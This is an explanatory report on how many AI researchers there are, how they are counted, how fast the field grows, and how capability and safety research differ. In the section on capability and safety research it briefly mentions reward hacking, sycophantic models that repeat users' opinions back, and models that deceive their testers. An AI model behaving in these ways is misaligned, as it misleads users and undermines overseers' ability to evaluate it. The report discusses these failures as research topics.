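# The size and growth of the AI research community and their effect on capability and safety research

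## Who AI researchers are and what they work on

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the production of new methods, systems and findings about machines that learn, reason or act. The AI research community consists of the people who do this work in universities, companies, governments and nonprofits. Nobody keeps a register of them, but it is possible to measure how many there are, what they are trying to build, whether their growing number changes the direction and speed of the work, and how much of the work aims at preventing harm. The answers vary greatly depending on who counts as a researcher.

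### Frontier staff, publishing researchers and AI developers

The AI research community can be divided roughly into three groups, each mostly contained in the next. The smallest group trains frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, at a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A much larger group publishes research papers. The largest group is all AI developers, the workers who design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, including those who never write a paper.

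A typical person in the middle circle is an engineer who spends weeks on one part of one model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Teams first collect and filter text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Other teams connect it to tools and filters, release it and monitor how it behaves. The engineer might be responsible for the software that removes duplicate pages from the training data, and this work may never be described publicly.

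Few organisations can do this work, mainly because it requires so much compute, meaning specialised chips and the software and infrastructure that keep them running. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) estimates the number of calculations in a training run with a common approximation, 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. One chip sustaining 400 trillion calculations a second would need about 475 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need about seventeen days. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers of frontier models run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs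 hundreds of millions of dollars in data, staff and compute.

Adapting an existing model is far cheaper. Bengio and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $10,000, excluding pre-training, for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese company's model, on the outputs of a stronger one. A university lab can afford that, which explains much of what the middle of the three groups works on. A typical member might be a doctoral student who downloads a model somebody else trained, changes one thing about how it learns or answers, measures the difference, and writes up the result with several co-authors.

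The broadest group is AI developers, whom the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, defines as people who build AI systems, as distinct from people who adopt AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. The definition includes project managers on technical AI teams but excludes cloud database administrators, who provide general infrastructure and need no AI-specific knowledge. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) applied this definition to American job postings and employee profiles, and estimated that the United States had roughly 519,000 AI developers in March 2026. Data scientists and data engineers were the most common occupations among them, so the typical AI developer is someone like a data engineer at an insurance company who builds the pipeline that feeds claims into a fraud-detection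 model.

Job titles are a poor guide to who belongs to the AI research community. Rathinam and Kinoshita classified 94% of machine learning engineer job postings from 2010 to early 2026 as AI development, but only 52% of data scientist postings.

The people who publish AI research and the people who build AI systems are overlapping but different groups. A mathematician who publishes a proof that a training method converges has done AI research, but a count of developers may leave her out because she hasn't built or deployed a system. A count of authors leaves out an engineer who builds duplicate-removal software at a frontier lab and publishes nothing.

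### How AI papers reach their readers

Most AI papers first appear as preprints, manuscripts that authors post online before peer review. They usually post them on arXiv, a free server that also carries physics, mathematics and other subjects. It grew from roughly 300 records in 1991 to about 244,000 in 2024 across all its fields, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). Preprints let other researchers build on a result months before it is reviewed.

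AI researchers formally publish their work mainly at a few large annual conferences, while many other sciences rely on journals. The biggest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In 2026 NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions, according to Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*. ICML received 26,600, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), an article on a peer-review experiment at that conference, and ICLR received 19,525, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026). AI journals review papers on a rolling schedule. Journal papers are a small part of the big conferences, and NeurIPS (2026) chose 88 for presentation at its December meeting.

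Conferences select papers by peer review. About three other researchers read each paper in full and score it, the authors may reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the scores and replies. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions. Review at ICLR is double blind, so reviewers do not see who wrote a paper, though authors may still post it as a preprint under their own names.

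Conference acceptance is a noisy signal of a paper's quality. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Arbuzov and colleagues note that both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Measures of the field based on conference papers therefore partly reflect chance decisions about submissions near the cut-off.

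A lot of safety research is published outside formal venues, so counts of peer-reviewed papers miss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and much of the newest work circulates as preprints and as posts on blogs such as LessWrong. They had to build their collection of safety research by hand, adding work from 35 organisations and some individual researchers to an earlier set of 383 papers. The final collection had 1,780 papers and excluded blog posts.

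A paper, wherever it appears, usually has to show a result on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A researcher runs the old method and the new one on the same questions and reports both scores. Because everyone can see who is ahead, researchers also treat a popular benchmark as a target.

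### Capability research and safety research

Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems do more, or do the same things better or more cheaply, such as by developing a method that lets a model solve harder programming problems. Safety research aims mainly to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Testing whether a model will give a stranger instructions for making a nerve agent is one example.

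The safety agenda grew out of worries about machines far more capable than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the agenda to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned those worries into five technical problems. One is reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. Another is keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from those in training.

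Capability and safety research also need different evidence. A capability researcher can succeed by showing one impressive thing that a system does, while a safety researcher often has to show that nobody can make the system do a particular thing, even by trying hard. A benchmark score of 99.9% is excellent for a product, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the remaining 0.1% is more informative for a safety claim, because those are the failures the claim has to rule out.

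People dispute what counts as safety research, partly because they disagree about which harms matter. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a wide definition that covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. They observe that safety researchers often endorse this definition when asked, then talk as though the field covered only catastrophes from future systems. Alongside their 1,780 safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences, so moving from a narrow definition to the wide one could roughly double the safety total in that collection. A definition based on "serious harm" falls between the two, but people can still disagree about which harms are serious.

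The harder part of the dispute concerns work that serves both purposes. The best-known example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) lists the technique as a way to align AI systems with human values, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini also class it as research on reducing harm. But people also prefer correct and useful answers, so the same training produces a better commercial assistant.

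Ren and colleagues tried to settle such cases with data. They combined the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks into a single score, weighting the benchmarks to maximize the differences between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by that score matched their ranking on safety benchmarks. The correlation with general capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades conversations by how well they suit human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by this measure tests of human preference measure capability about as well as benchmarks designed for that purpose.

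That result is about benchmarks, on models from 2024 and earlier, and does not establish that human feedback does nothing for safety. Some safety measures also did not rise with capability. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's opinion back to them, the correlation was −66.8%, meaning that more capable models behaved worse. Still, a higher preference score does not show that a laboratory's model is safer, and Ren and colleagues call the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing".

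Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between input and output. It matters for safety because tests of behaviour may miss a model that deceives its testers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe interpretability as a way to predict and steer such a system from knowledge of its internal workings. But an engineer who can see which internal step produces a wrong answer can also repair that step and ship a more capable product. When research meant to make AI systems safer also makes them more capable, the gain is called a capability spillover. The possibility of spillover does not by itself make interpretability a form of capability research, and how often it happens is an empirical question.

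Robustness is the ability to keep working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Whether research on it counts as safety or capability work seems to depend on the conditions. A car that recognises pedestrians in snow is safer and also easier to sell. Ren and colleagues suggest that robustness to changed conditions may not be distinct from general capability, but they also cite methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable overall.

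Classifying papers by their main purpose is workable, but it requires judging motives from a title and an abstract. Two careful people can classify the same paper differently, so any estimate of the share of AI research that goes to safety depends partly on who classified the papers.

### Full-time equivalents and doubling times

People also divide their time, so head counts are misleading. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full working time, so two researchers who each spend half their week on safety count as one FTE. For example, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS 2026 required about 92,000 full reviews. If each review took two hours, the total was 184,000 hours. A working year has about 2,000 hours, so reviewing took 92 FTEs for a year, although far more than 92 people shared the work. At three hours per review, the figure would be 138 FTEs.

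Growth needs a common unit as well, and the usual one is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If a quantity grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it has multiplied by (1 + g)ᵗ. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, which works out at about 27.5% a year. The formula then gives 0.693 / 0.243, or roughly 2.9 years. Using only the last year, when submissions grew by 42%, the doubling time drops to about two years. The same conference yields both figures, so a doubling time means little without its dates.

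A doubling figure also means little unless we know what doubled. Submission counts don't show how many researchers there are, because one author can submit many papers. *Rejoinder* attributes part of the surge in submissions to AI tools that speed up research. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author among the conference's reviewers, and it links much of the recent rise across machine learning conferences to papers whose authors are not qualified to review. The number of papers can therefore double while the number of people qualified to review them grows much more slowly.

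## How AI researchers are counted and how many there are

Estimates of the size of the AI research community range from about 20,000 people to well over a million. Most of the disagreement comes from whom people counted, and much of the rest from where they looked. One of the better current figures is about 523,000 people in 21 countries who have published AI research or released AI inventions, data or models. Another is Rathinam and Kinoshita's estimate of 519,000 AI developers in the United States alone. The two figures are close only by coincidence, and they describe different populations, neither of which includes anyone in China.

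The three main ways to estimate the number of AI researchers are to count the names on papers, to search online employment profiles, and to run a classifier over job advertisements and scale up the result.

### Names on papers

An author count estimates the size of a research community by counting the people who published in a chosen collection of conferences, journals or preprints during a given period. Analysts extract the author list from every paper and work out which names belong to the same person.

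The hard part of counting researchers is matching names to people. If two researchers are both called Wei Zhang, a program that compares only names treats them as one person, and the count comes out too low. If one woman publishes as J. Smith, then as Jane Smith and later under a married name, the program counts her as three people. Affiliations help to tell people apart, but students and junior researchers often change universities. Merging is probably a bigger problem in AI than in most fields, because so many AI researchers have Chinese names, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same in Latin letters.

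Astronomy offers a clear example of the method. For *Demographics and Growth of the Astronomy and Astrophysics Community*, Knödlseder (2026) extracted 716,990 publications from the field's main bibliographic database, matched the names, and recorded the first and last year in which each author published. If a name reappeared after a gap of more than ten years, he treated it as a second person. He found 59,940 authors for 2025. A few authors in the database had apparently been active for more than seventy years, which he attributed to the program merging different people with the same name.

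Not every astronomer publishes every year, so he also had to estimate how many were missing. For each past year he took everyone whose career, from first paper to last, included that year, and checked how many of them had published nothing in it. That fraction, f, averaged about 40%, which gives

total community = authors this year / (1 − f) = 59,940 / 0.6 ≈ 100,000

The estimate depends on the ten-year rule. A maximum gap of five years lowers f to 0.31 and the total to 86,900, while a gap of fifteen years raises them to 0.46 and about 110,000. Knödlseder compared his figures with the reported staff of selected institutes and judged the total accurate to about 20%.

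Author counts also include many people who do research only briefly. In Knödlseder's astronomy data, 24% of the 2025 authors were publishing for the first time, and half had been publishing for seven years or less. A doctoral student who writes one paper on image recognition and then joins a bank did AI research that year, but a government planning a research institute can't rely on her. The share of newcomers is probably higher in AI, because faster-growing fields have proportionally more beginners. The number of astronomers has grown by about 5% a year over the last decade, far more slowly than submissions to the big AI conferences.

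The firmest count of AI authors comes from a single conference, the fortieth annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held in January 2026. The conference proceedings, AAAI's *Vol. 40 No. 47* (2026), report over 75,000 unique authors across nearly 29,000 submissions. This is close to a minimum for the number of people worldwide who write AI papers. It includes people whose papers AAAI rejected but leaves out everyone who sent their work elsewhere that season. VentureBeat (2019) reported that 22,400 people had papers at top AI conferences in 2018, but that figure covers only published papers, so comparing the two doesn't give a growth rate.

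The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a much wider count. Its figures come from Zeki, a data company that identifies people by their observable AI output, such as research, data repositories and new models, so an engineer who releases a model without writing a paper can still be counted. For 2025, Zeki found 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the United Kingdom and 31,450 in Canada. The total for all 21 countries listed in the AI Index is about 523,000.

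Zeki leaves out China, and its coverage of the rest of East Asia also looks thin. It found 6,280 people in Japan and 13,960 in the Netherlands, although Japan has about seven times the population. It found only 5,960 in South Korea, which the same AI Index ranks first for AI patents per inhabitant. Zeki is therefore probably missing many people whose work appears in Korean or Japanese. The AI Index charts also label the people counted as "top" authors and inventors, which suggests a quality threshold, though a total of half a million seems too large for a very selective one.

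Some of the people counted are not researchers in the academic sense. About 42% of the Americans in the data, or roughly 93,000 people, hold doctorates, compared with about 19% of those in India. Counting only people with PhDs would therefore cut the American figure by more than half.

### Employment profiles

A profile count estimates the size of a community by counting online employment profiles that list chosen job titles, skills or degrees. The profiles usually come from LinkedIn or from a company that aggregates similar profiles. This method can include engineers who never publish.

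The main weakness of LinkedIn data is that people describe themselves. Someone who has finished an online course may list "deep learning" as a skill, while a senior researcher at a frontier company may give a vague job title and list no skills. Coverage also differs by country. *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI site, says its country comparisons normally include only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force. India is below that threshold but is included because of its economic importance.

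The largest recent profile count is *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface. Interface started with data on 616 million people, gathered by the company Revelio Labs mostly from public profiles, and identified about 1.6 million AI workers in 84 countries as of September 2025. It then used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to assign each profile to one of three tiers. The lowest tier contains non-technical staff in the AI industry and people who are interested in AI but work in another field. The middle tier contains software and data professionals, who may use simple techniques such as linear regression. Only the top tier contains researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the family of methods behind today's leading systems.

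So the headline figure of 1.6 million includes many people whom nobody would call AI researchers. In Germany, for example, Interface places just over 17,000 people in the top tier, more than 75,000 in the middle and nearly 25,000 in the lowest, for a total of about 117,000. Zeki counted 48,520 German authors and inventors in the same year. Interface's top-tier count, its total and Zeki's count are each defensible for some purpose.

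If the German proportions held in all 84 countries, the top tier would contain about 230,000 people. The true number is probably lower because, according to Interface, Germany has one of the EU's highest concentrations of such workers. China is again missing. Interface attributes this to the limited reach of professional profile sites there and warns against drawing conclusions from it about China's workforce.

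The language model agreed with human classifiers on 80% of a test set of 100 profiles. Interface argues that totals are more reliable than individual classifications because errors partly cancel. Errors cancel if the model wrongly adds about as many people to a tier as it wrongly excludes. But when the group being counted is much smaller than the rest of the population, even a low error rate among the rest can greatly inflate the count.

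*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many people at IT consultancies, which build and run software for other companies, could do machine learning research. Funders might redirect such people to safety work. The team screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning consulting, with about 3.27 million employees between them. Two reviewers labelled 585 LinkedIn résumés by hand as showing research talent or not, and the team used these labels to choose keyword filters and language models that could make the same judgement. A statistical model then combined the results from the filters and language models into an estimate for each firm. The central estimate was 1,121 people across all 403 firms, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165.

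The interval is so wide because even a low false-positive rate produces many errors when few people qualify. The final estimator caught 79% of the research-capable people in the validation data and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the others. If the true number among 3.27 million employees is 1,121, an estimator with those error rates would correctly flag about 890 of them and wrongly flag about 242,000 other people. Getting a sensible total from those results requires an assumption made in advance about how rare research talent is in such firms, and Schons and colleagues built assumptions of this kind into their model.

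Those assumptions do not hold for every company. For Anthropic, which had 2,000 employees, the method counted nine research staff. Schons and colleagues call this implausible and attribute it to settings that suited consultancies and to the lack of full résumé readings for Anthropic.

They also had some direct evidence that the talent exists. Eight organisations carried out a three-day research programming task, and five did well enough for at least a conditional recommendation. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to hire such a firm, but it barely affects the size of the community, because even the top of the interval, 3,165 people, is less than 1% of Zeki's total.

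### Job advertisements

The third method, which Rathinam and Kinoshita used to reach their American total, starts from job postings. Subject experts first read 1,023 postings and marked 230 as AI development jobs. They judged mainly by title and duties, because many employers now list AI skills for jobs that only involve using AI tools.

The team then wrote more than 60 rules for labelling postings automatically. The phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counts towards AI development, for example, and the job title "attorney" counts against it. Some of the rules were questions put to a language model. A program used the patterns of agreement and disagreement among the rules to give 50,000 postings provisional labels, and Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a simple classifier on these postings. They ran it on 484.6 million American postings from January 2010 to February 2026, and it picked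 out about 1.6 million, including 331,445 from 2025.

Postings are not people, so one more step is necessary:

AI developers = sum over all occupations of (AI share of postings × people employed)

About 52% of job postings for data scientists are for AI development, so if a country employs 100,000 data scientists, about 52,000 of them are included in the total. This method relies on vacancies being a fair sample of existing jobs, and Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption probably makes the estimate too high, because fast-growing teams advertise more vacancies per employee, so AI jobs are likely to make up a larger share of postings than of the workforce.

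The classifier's test results are also less informative than they look, because AI jobs made up over 40% of the test but less than 1% of the real labour market. On 108 postings that the experts had labelled separately, the classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs and wrongly added seven others. If it wrongly matched just one in a thousand ordinary postings in the real market, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million matches would be false. A test with 63 ordinary postings cannot detect an error rate that low.

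The definition of an AI worker affects the count far more than either of these errors. CSET's older method counted everyone in the occupations it selected. Rathinam and Kinoshita applied it to the same labour market and got nearly 28 million AI workers, about 54 times their own estimate.

### Why the estimates of 2017 to 2020 disagreed

Definitions caused the same trouble a few years earlier, when companies and governments first worried about a shortage of AI talent. In December 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent put the number of AI researchers and practitioners worldwide at 200,000 to 300,000. According to Slashdot, about 200,000 of the 300,000 already worked in various industries and the other 100,000 were students, though Tencent gave little detail on how it reached these numbers. Tencent said in the same report that fewer than 1,000 people could steer the direction of AI research,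 according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent*.

A few months later Element AI, a Montreal company that built AI systems for businesses, published a figure of 22,064. It had searched LinkedIn for people with a doctorate whose profiles mentioned concepts such as deep learning and who could program in Python or with certain AI software. It also filtered people by the date of their doctorate, but press accounts disagree about how. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* reports that Element AI included people who earned their PhDs since 2015. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* reports that it included those who earned them no later than 2015, so that everyone had some years of work experience. That reason makes BetaKit's version more plausible. IndustryWeek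 reports that the total without the filter was as many as 90,000, so the filter removed about three-quarters of the people.

When Element AI narrowed its search to profiles listing more specialised software, the count fell to 6,138. The company had earlier estimated fewer than 10,000 from a search of people active at academic conferences. Using broadly the same sources, it had grounds to report a total of 6,000, 10,000, 22,000 or 90,000.

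The 2018 search also barely covered China. FactorDaily lists 9,010 of the researchers Element AI found as being in the United States and 413 in China, fewer than the 441 in Switzerland. China was already publishing a lot of AI research, and the low number mostly reflects how few people there used LinkedIn.

In 2020 Element AI counted 477,956 people in the AI industry, almost 22 times its 2018 figure. Element AI (2020) said it had broadened the survey to cover machine learning engineering, technical implementation and data architecture, the jobs that turn research into products. BetaKit reported that 61% of those counted were in productization, 38% in engineering and 1% in research.

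One percent of 477,956 is about 4,800 researchers, nearly four-fifths fewer than the 22,064 Element AI counted in 2018. Its total rose enormously over the same two years. Neither change is good evidence of how the number of people in AI changed, because the company used a different counting method each time. In 2018 it counted people with a doctorate and the right skills, whatever their jobs. In 2020 it counted people by their role in industry, and most people in industry with AI doctorates presumably held engineering roles.

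The edition in between, Element AI (2019), kept closer to the original definition. It found 36,524 specialists, 66% more than the year before, while the number of authors at leading AI conferences grew by 19%. Real hiring may explain part of that gap, but AI was fashionable, and people could also join the count by adding a few words to their profiles.

Commercial motives may also have played a part. Element AI sold its services to companies that couldn't hire their own experts, and IndustryWeek pointed out that the firm benefited if such experts seemed rare. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, replied that he wanted governments and universities to train more people. Tencent wrote its report with a recruitment website. CSET's *US AI Workforce* gave a simpler explanation, that there was no accepted definition of an "AI expert". Element AI's own numbers support that explanation, because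 changing the definition changed them more than any plausible bias could.

### The missing count for China

The Zeki and Interface data do not cover China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country. A July 2025 report by Digital Science, which runs a large database of research publications, put the number of active AI researchers in China at 30,000, according to Information Today. This is the best recent published figure, but it almost certainly undercounts the people there who write AI papers.

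About 20,000 of the nearly 29,000 papers submitted to AAAI came from China. If authors are split between countries in the same proportions as papers, about 52,000 people from China submitted to that one conference.

This is probably because Digital Science works from a narrow set of papers. Its *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gives about 60,000 AI publications worldwide for 2024, whereas the AI Index counts about 258,000 a year. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports 273,900 publications from China alone, or 29% of the world total, which implies about 944,000 worldwide. The count of 30,000 is plausible for people who publish regularly in the venues Digital Science recognises, but it leaves out people who publish elsewhere.

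### Checking the totals against the number of papers

Paper totals offer a way to test these counts, because the number of people who publish in a year follows from a simple identity:

people = papers × authors per paper / papers per author

The figure of 258,000 papers comes from the AI Index. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) reports an average of 4.2 authors per paper in 2021 across 41 AI conferences and 139 journals. Multiplying the two gives about 1.08 million places on author lists. If the average author fills two places in a year, about 540,000 people published AI research, or about 360,000 if the average is three.

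The divisor of two or three papers per person is an assumption. The AAAI figures provide a partial check, since 29,000 submissions with 4.2 authors each and 75,000 distinct people give 1.6 papers per person. Most active researchers also publish elsewhere during the year, which raises the average, but the many students with only one paper lower it. Using 1.6 for the whole year would give about 670,000 people. The number of authors per paper may also have changed. Zhou and colleagues found that it doubled between 1990 and 2021, and if it has since reached five, every estimate here would rise by about a fifth.

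The choice of paper collection matters far more than either. The calculation combines the AI Index's papers with an average from a more selective set, and other collections would give very different results. The smallest is a Chinese data firm's set of 14,786 papers for 2024, described in an article in the technology outlet TMTPost (zhangxinyue, 2025).

| Collection of AI papers | Papers in a year | People, at three papers each | People, at two papers each |
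|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese data firm, in zhangxinyue | 14,786 | 21,000 | 31,000 |
| Digital Science | about 60,000 | 84,000 | 126,000 |
| AI Index, from Stanford HAI | about 258,000 | 361,000 | 542,000 |
| World total implied by Yicai | about 944,000 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million |

The narrow collections include only selected papers from the core of the field. The broadest probably includes much work that applies AI to medicine, engineering or finance. Whether a radiologist who tests a tumour detector counts as an AI researcher is a matter of judgment. The AI Index's collection is a reasonable middle choice, but there is no objectively correct one.

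With that collection, the check agrees fairly well with Zeki. Suppose that 40% of active AI researchers publish nothing in a given year, as in astronomy, and that China accounts for 29% of the rest of the calculation, as in Yicai's paper counts. The community outside China then comes to between 430,000 and 640,000 people, which includes Zeki's 523,000. This is only mildly reassuring, because the 40% comes from another field and the 29% comes from different papers than the other figures.

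The same 29% gives a rough number for China. If the number of Chinese authors is proportional to the number of Chinese papers, about 105,000 to 157,000 people there publish AI research in a year, several times Information Today's figure of 30,000. The best available estimate is probably "somewhere above 100,000", which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Which figure fits which question

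An estimated 360,000 to 540,000 people worldwide publish AI research in a year, though the real uncertainty is wider than that range. Zeki's figures are better for comparing countries in Europe and North America. For questions about jobs, training or visas in the United States, the 519,000 AI developers are the relevant group, even though most of them probably never publish anything. The number of people worldwide who work hands-on with deep learning is harder to estimate, but based on Interface's top tier, it may be up to about 200,000 outside China.

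These totals are of little use for counting the people who train frontier models or work on safety. Both groups are smaller than the rounding error in the totals, so it is better to count them organisation by organisation.

| Estimate | People included | Place | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–300,000 | AI researchers and practitioners; the upper figure includes students | World | 2017 | Tencent report, little detail on method |
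| 22,064 | People with a PhD and AI skills | World, weak in Asia | 2018 | Element AI's LinkedIn search, in BetaKit |
| 477,956 | People in the AI industry, about 1% of them in research | World | 2020 | Self-reported profiles, in BetaKit |
| 30,000 | Active AI researchers | China | 2025 | Digital Science report, in Information Today |
| about 1.6 million | AI workers, from AI-literate staff to deep learning researchers | 84 countries, without mainland China | September 2025 | Profiles sorted by a language model, Interface |
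| 1,121 (252–3,165) | Staff capable of machine learning research | 403 IT consultancies | Mid-2025 | Résumés, keywords and language models, Schons and colleagues |
| 220,520 | AI authors and inventors | United States | 2025 | Observable AI output, Zeki data in Stanford HAI |
| about 523,000 | AI authors and inventors | 21 countries, without China | 2025 | Sum of the same Zeki data |
| over 75,000 | Authors of papers submitted to one conference | World | January 2026 meeting | Submission records, AAAI |
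| about 519,000 | AI developers | United States | March 2026 | Classifier on job postings, scaled by employment, Rathinam and Kinoshita |
| 360,000–540,000 | People who publish AI research in a year | World | About 2024 | Papers × authors per paper / papers per author |

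## How fast the community has grown and why

AI research has grown unevenly since the field took its name from a small summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In the early 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and attendance at AI conferences rose with the spending. But the systems were costly to maintain, customers lost interest, and by the end of the decade attendance was falling.

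NeurIPS began in 1987, near the end of that boom, and was still small more than twenty years later. Its fact sheet for the latest meeting lists 1,354 attendees in 2010 and 1,676 in 2012 (NeurIPS, 2025). In the autumn of 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the best-known image recognition contest by a wide margin. NeurIPS attendance then climbed to 3,852 in 2015, 8,008 in 2017 and 13,000 in 2019. From 2012 to 2019 it grew by 34% a year, doubling about every 2.4 years.

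The pandemic makes the later figures harder to interpret. In 2020 NeurIPS was entirely virtual, so attending required no travel, and 22,823 people took part. In 2022 it was back in a physical venue, with attendance of 15,390. Attendance reached 19,756 in 2024 and about 26,400 in 2025, although the 2025 figures for each site and for virtual attendance add up to roughly 27,300. Growth averaged about 12.5% a year between 2019 and 2025, little more than a third of the earlier pace. NeurIPS still accounted for about a quarter of the 101,120 attendances that Stanford HAI counted at major AI conferences in 2025, a total that counts people once for each conference they attended.

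### Why one measure gives 9% a year and another 30%

Attendance is only one measure of growth, and others give very different rates. The broadest count of papers over time comes from Stanford HAI and covers English-language AI publications in computer science. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, counted the papers at five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) and found a tenfold rise in ten years. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at the same conferences, except with the main conferences on language (ACL) and computer vision (CVPR) in place of AAAI and IJCAI, and found slightly faster growth.

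| Measure | Period | First value | Last value | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications in computer science, Stanford HAI | 2013–2024 | 102,000 | 258,000 | 9% | 8.2 years |
| NeurIPS attendance, NeurIPS | 2010–2025 | 1,354 | about 26,400 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Papers at five conferences, Coakley and colleagues | 2014–2024 | 1,206 | 12,026 | 26% | 3.0 years |
| Papers at five conferences, Khanbayov and Kurban | 2017–2025 | 2,445 | 19,800 | 30% | 2.7 years |
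| AI projects on GitHub, Stanford HAI | 2011–2025 | 1,549 | 5.6 million | 80% | 1.2 years |

The GitHub row is the least useful for counting researchers, because anyone can quickly start a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Only about 207,000 of the 5.6 million projects have been starred, or bookmarked, by ten or more users.

Some of the gap between 9% and 26% is an artefact, because IJCAI did not meet in 2014 and the count by Coakley and colleagues therefore starts from four conferences and ends with five. Most of the gap seems to exist because the most prestigious conferences grew much faster than conferences in general. In the broad count, conferences' share of AI papers fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number of conference papers rose from roughly 37,000 to about 62,000, which is growth of under 5% a year. The true rate is probably somewhat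 higher, because databases are slow to record that a preprint has since appeared at a conference.

Those conferences grow because they accept a fairly steady fraction of submissions, so when submissions double, the number of "top" papers roughly doubles too. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%. CVPR's acceptance rate has stayed in the low-to-mid 20s in percent for years, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026). Part of the tenfold rise is therefore probably work that would once have gone to a smaller conference.

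None of these measures counts people. Rearranging the identity from the previous section gives, for small rates,

growth in people ≈ growth in papers + growth in authors per paper − growth in papers per author

Zhou and colleagues found that the number of authors per paper doubled between 1990 and 2021, or grew a little over 2% a year. If the average author's output had stayed constant, the number of people publishing AI research would have grown by about 11% a year since 2013, doubling in six and a half years. If output per author rose, the community grew more slowly.

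There is some evidence that output per author rose, at least at the top conferences. Element AI reported 19% more authors at leading conferences in 2018 than a year earlier, while the number of papers in Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences rose by 48% that year. The two sets of conferences differ, so this is a loose comparison, but the gap is large. I think a single growth rate for the community would be too precise. Something like 10% a year is plausible for the number of people who publish in AI, and perhaps double that for the number at the leading venues.

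CVPR 2026 received 16,092 papers, 24% more than in 2025, and accepted 4,089. Submissions to NeurIPS rose 42%. NeurIPS also accepted 102 workshops for its December meeting in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, up from 63 a year earlier (NeurIPS, 2026).

Adding up the submissions to different conferences would count many papers more than once, because authors usually send a rejected paper somewhere else. If authors always resubmitted and each attempt had a one-in-four chance of being accepted, the average paper would be submitted 1 / 0.25 = 4 times, including the successful attempt.

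### What drew people in

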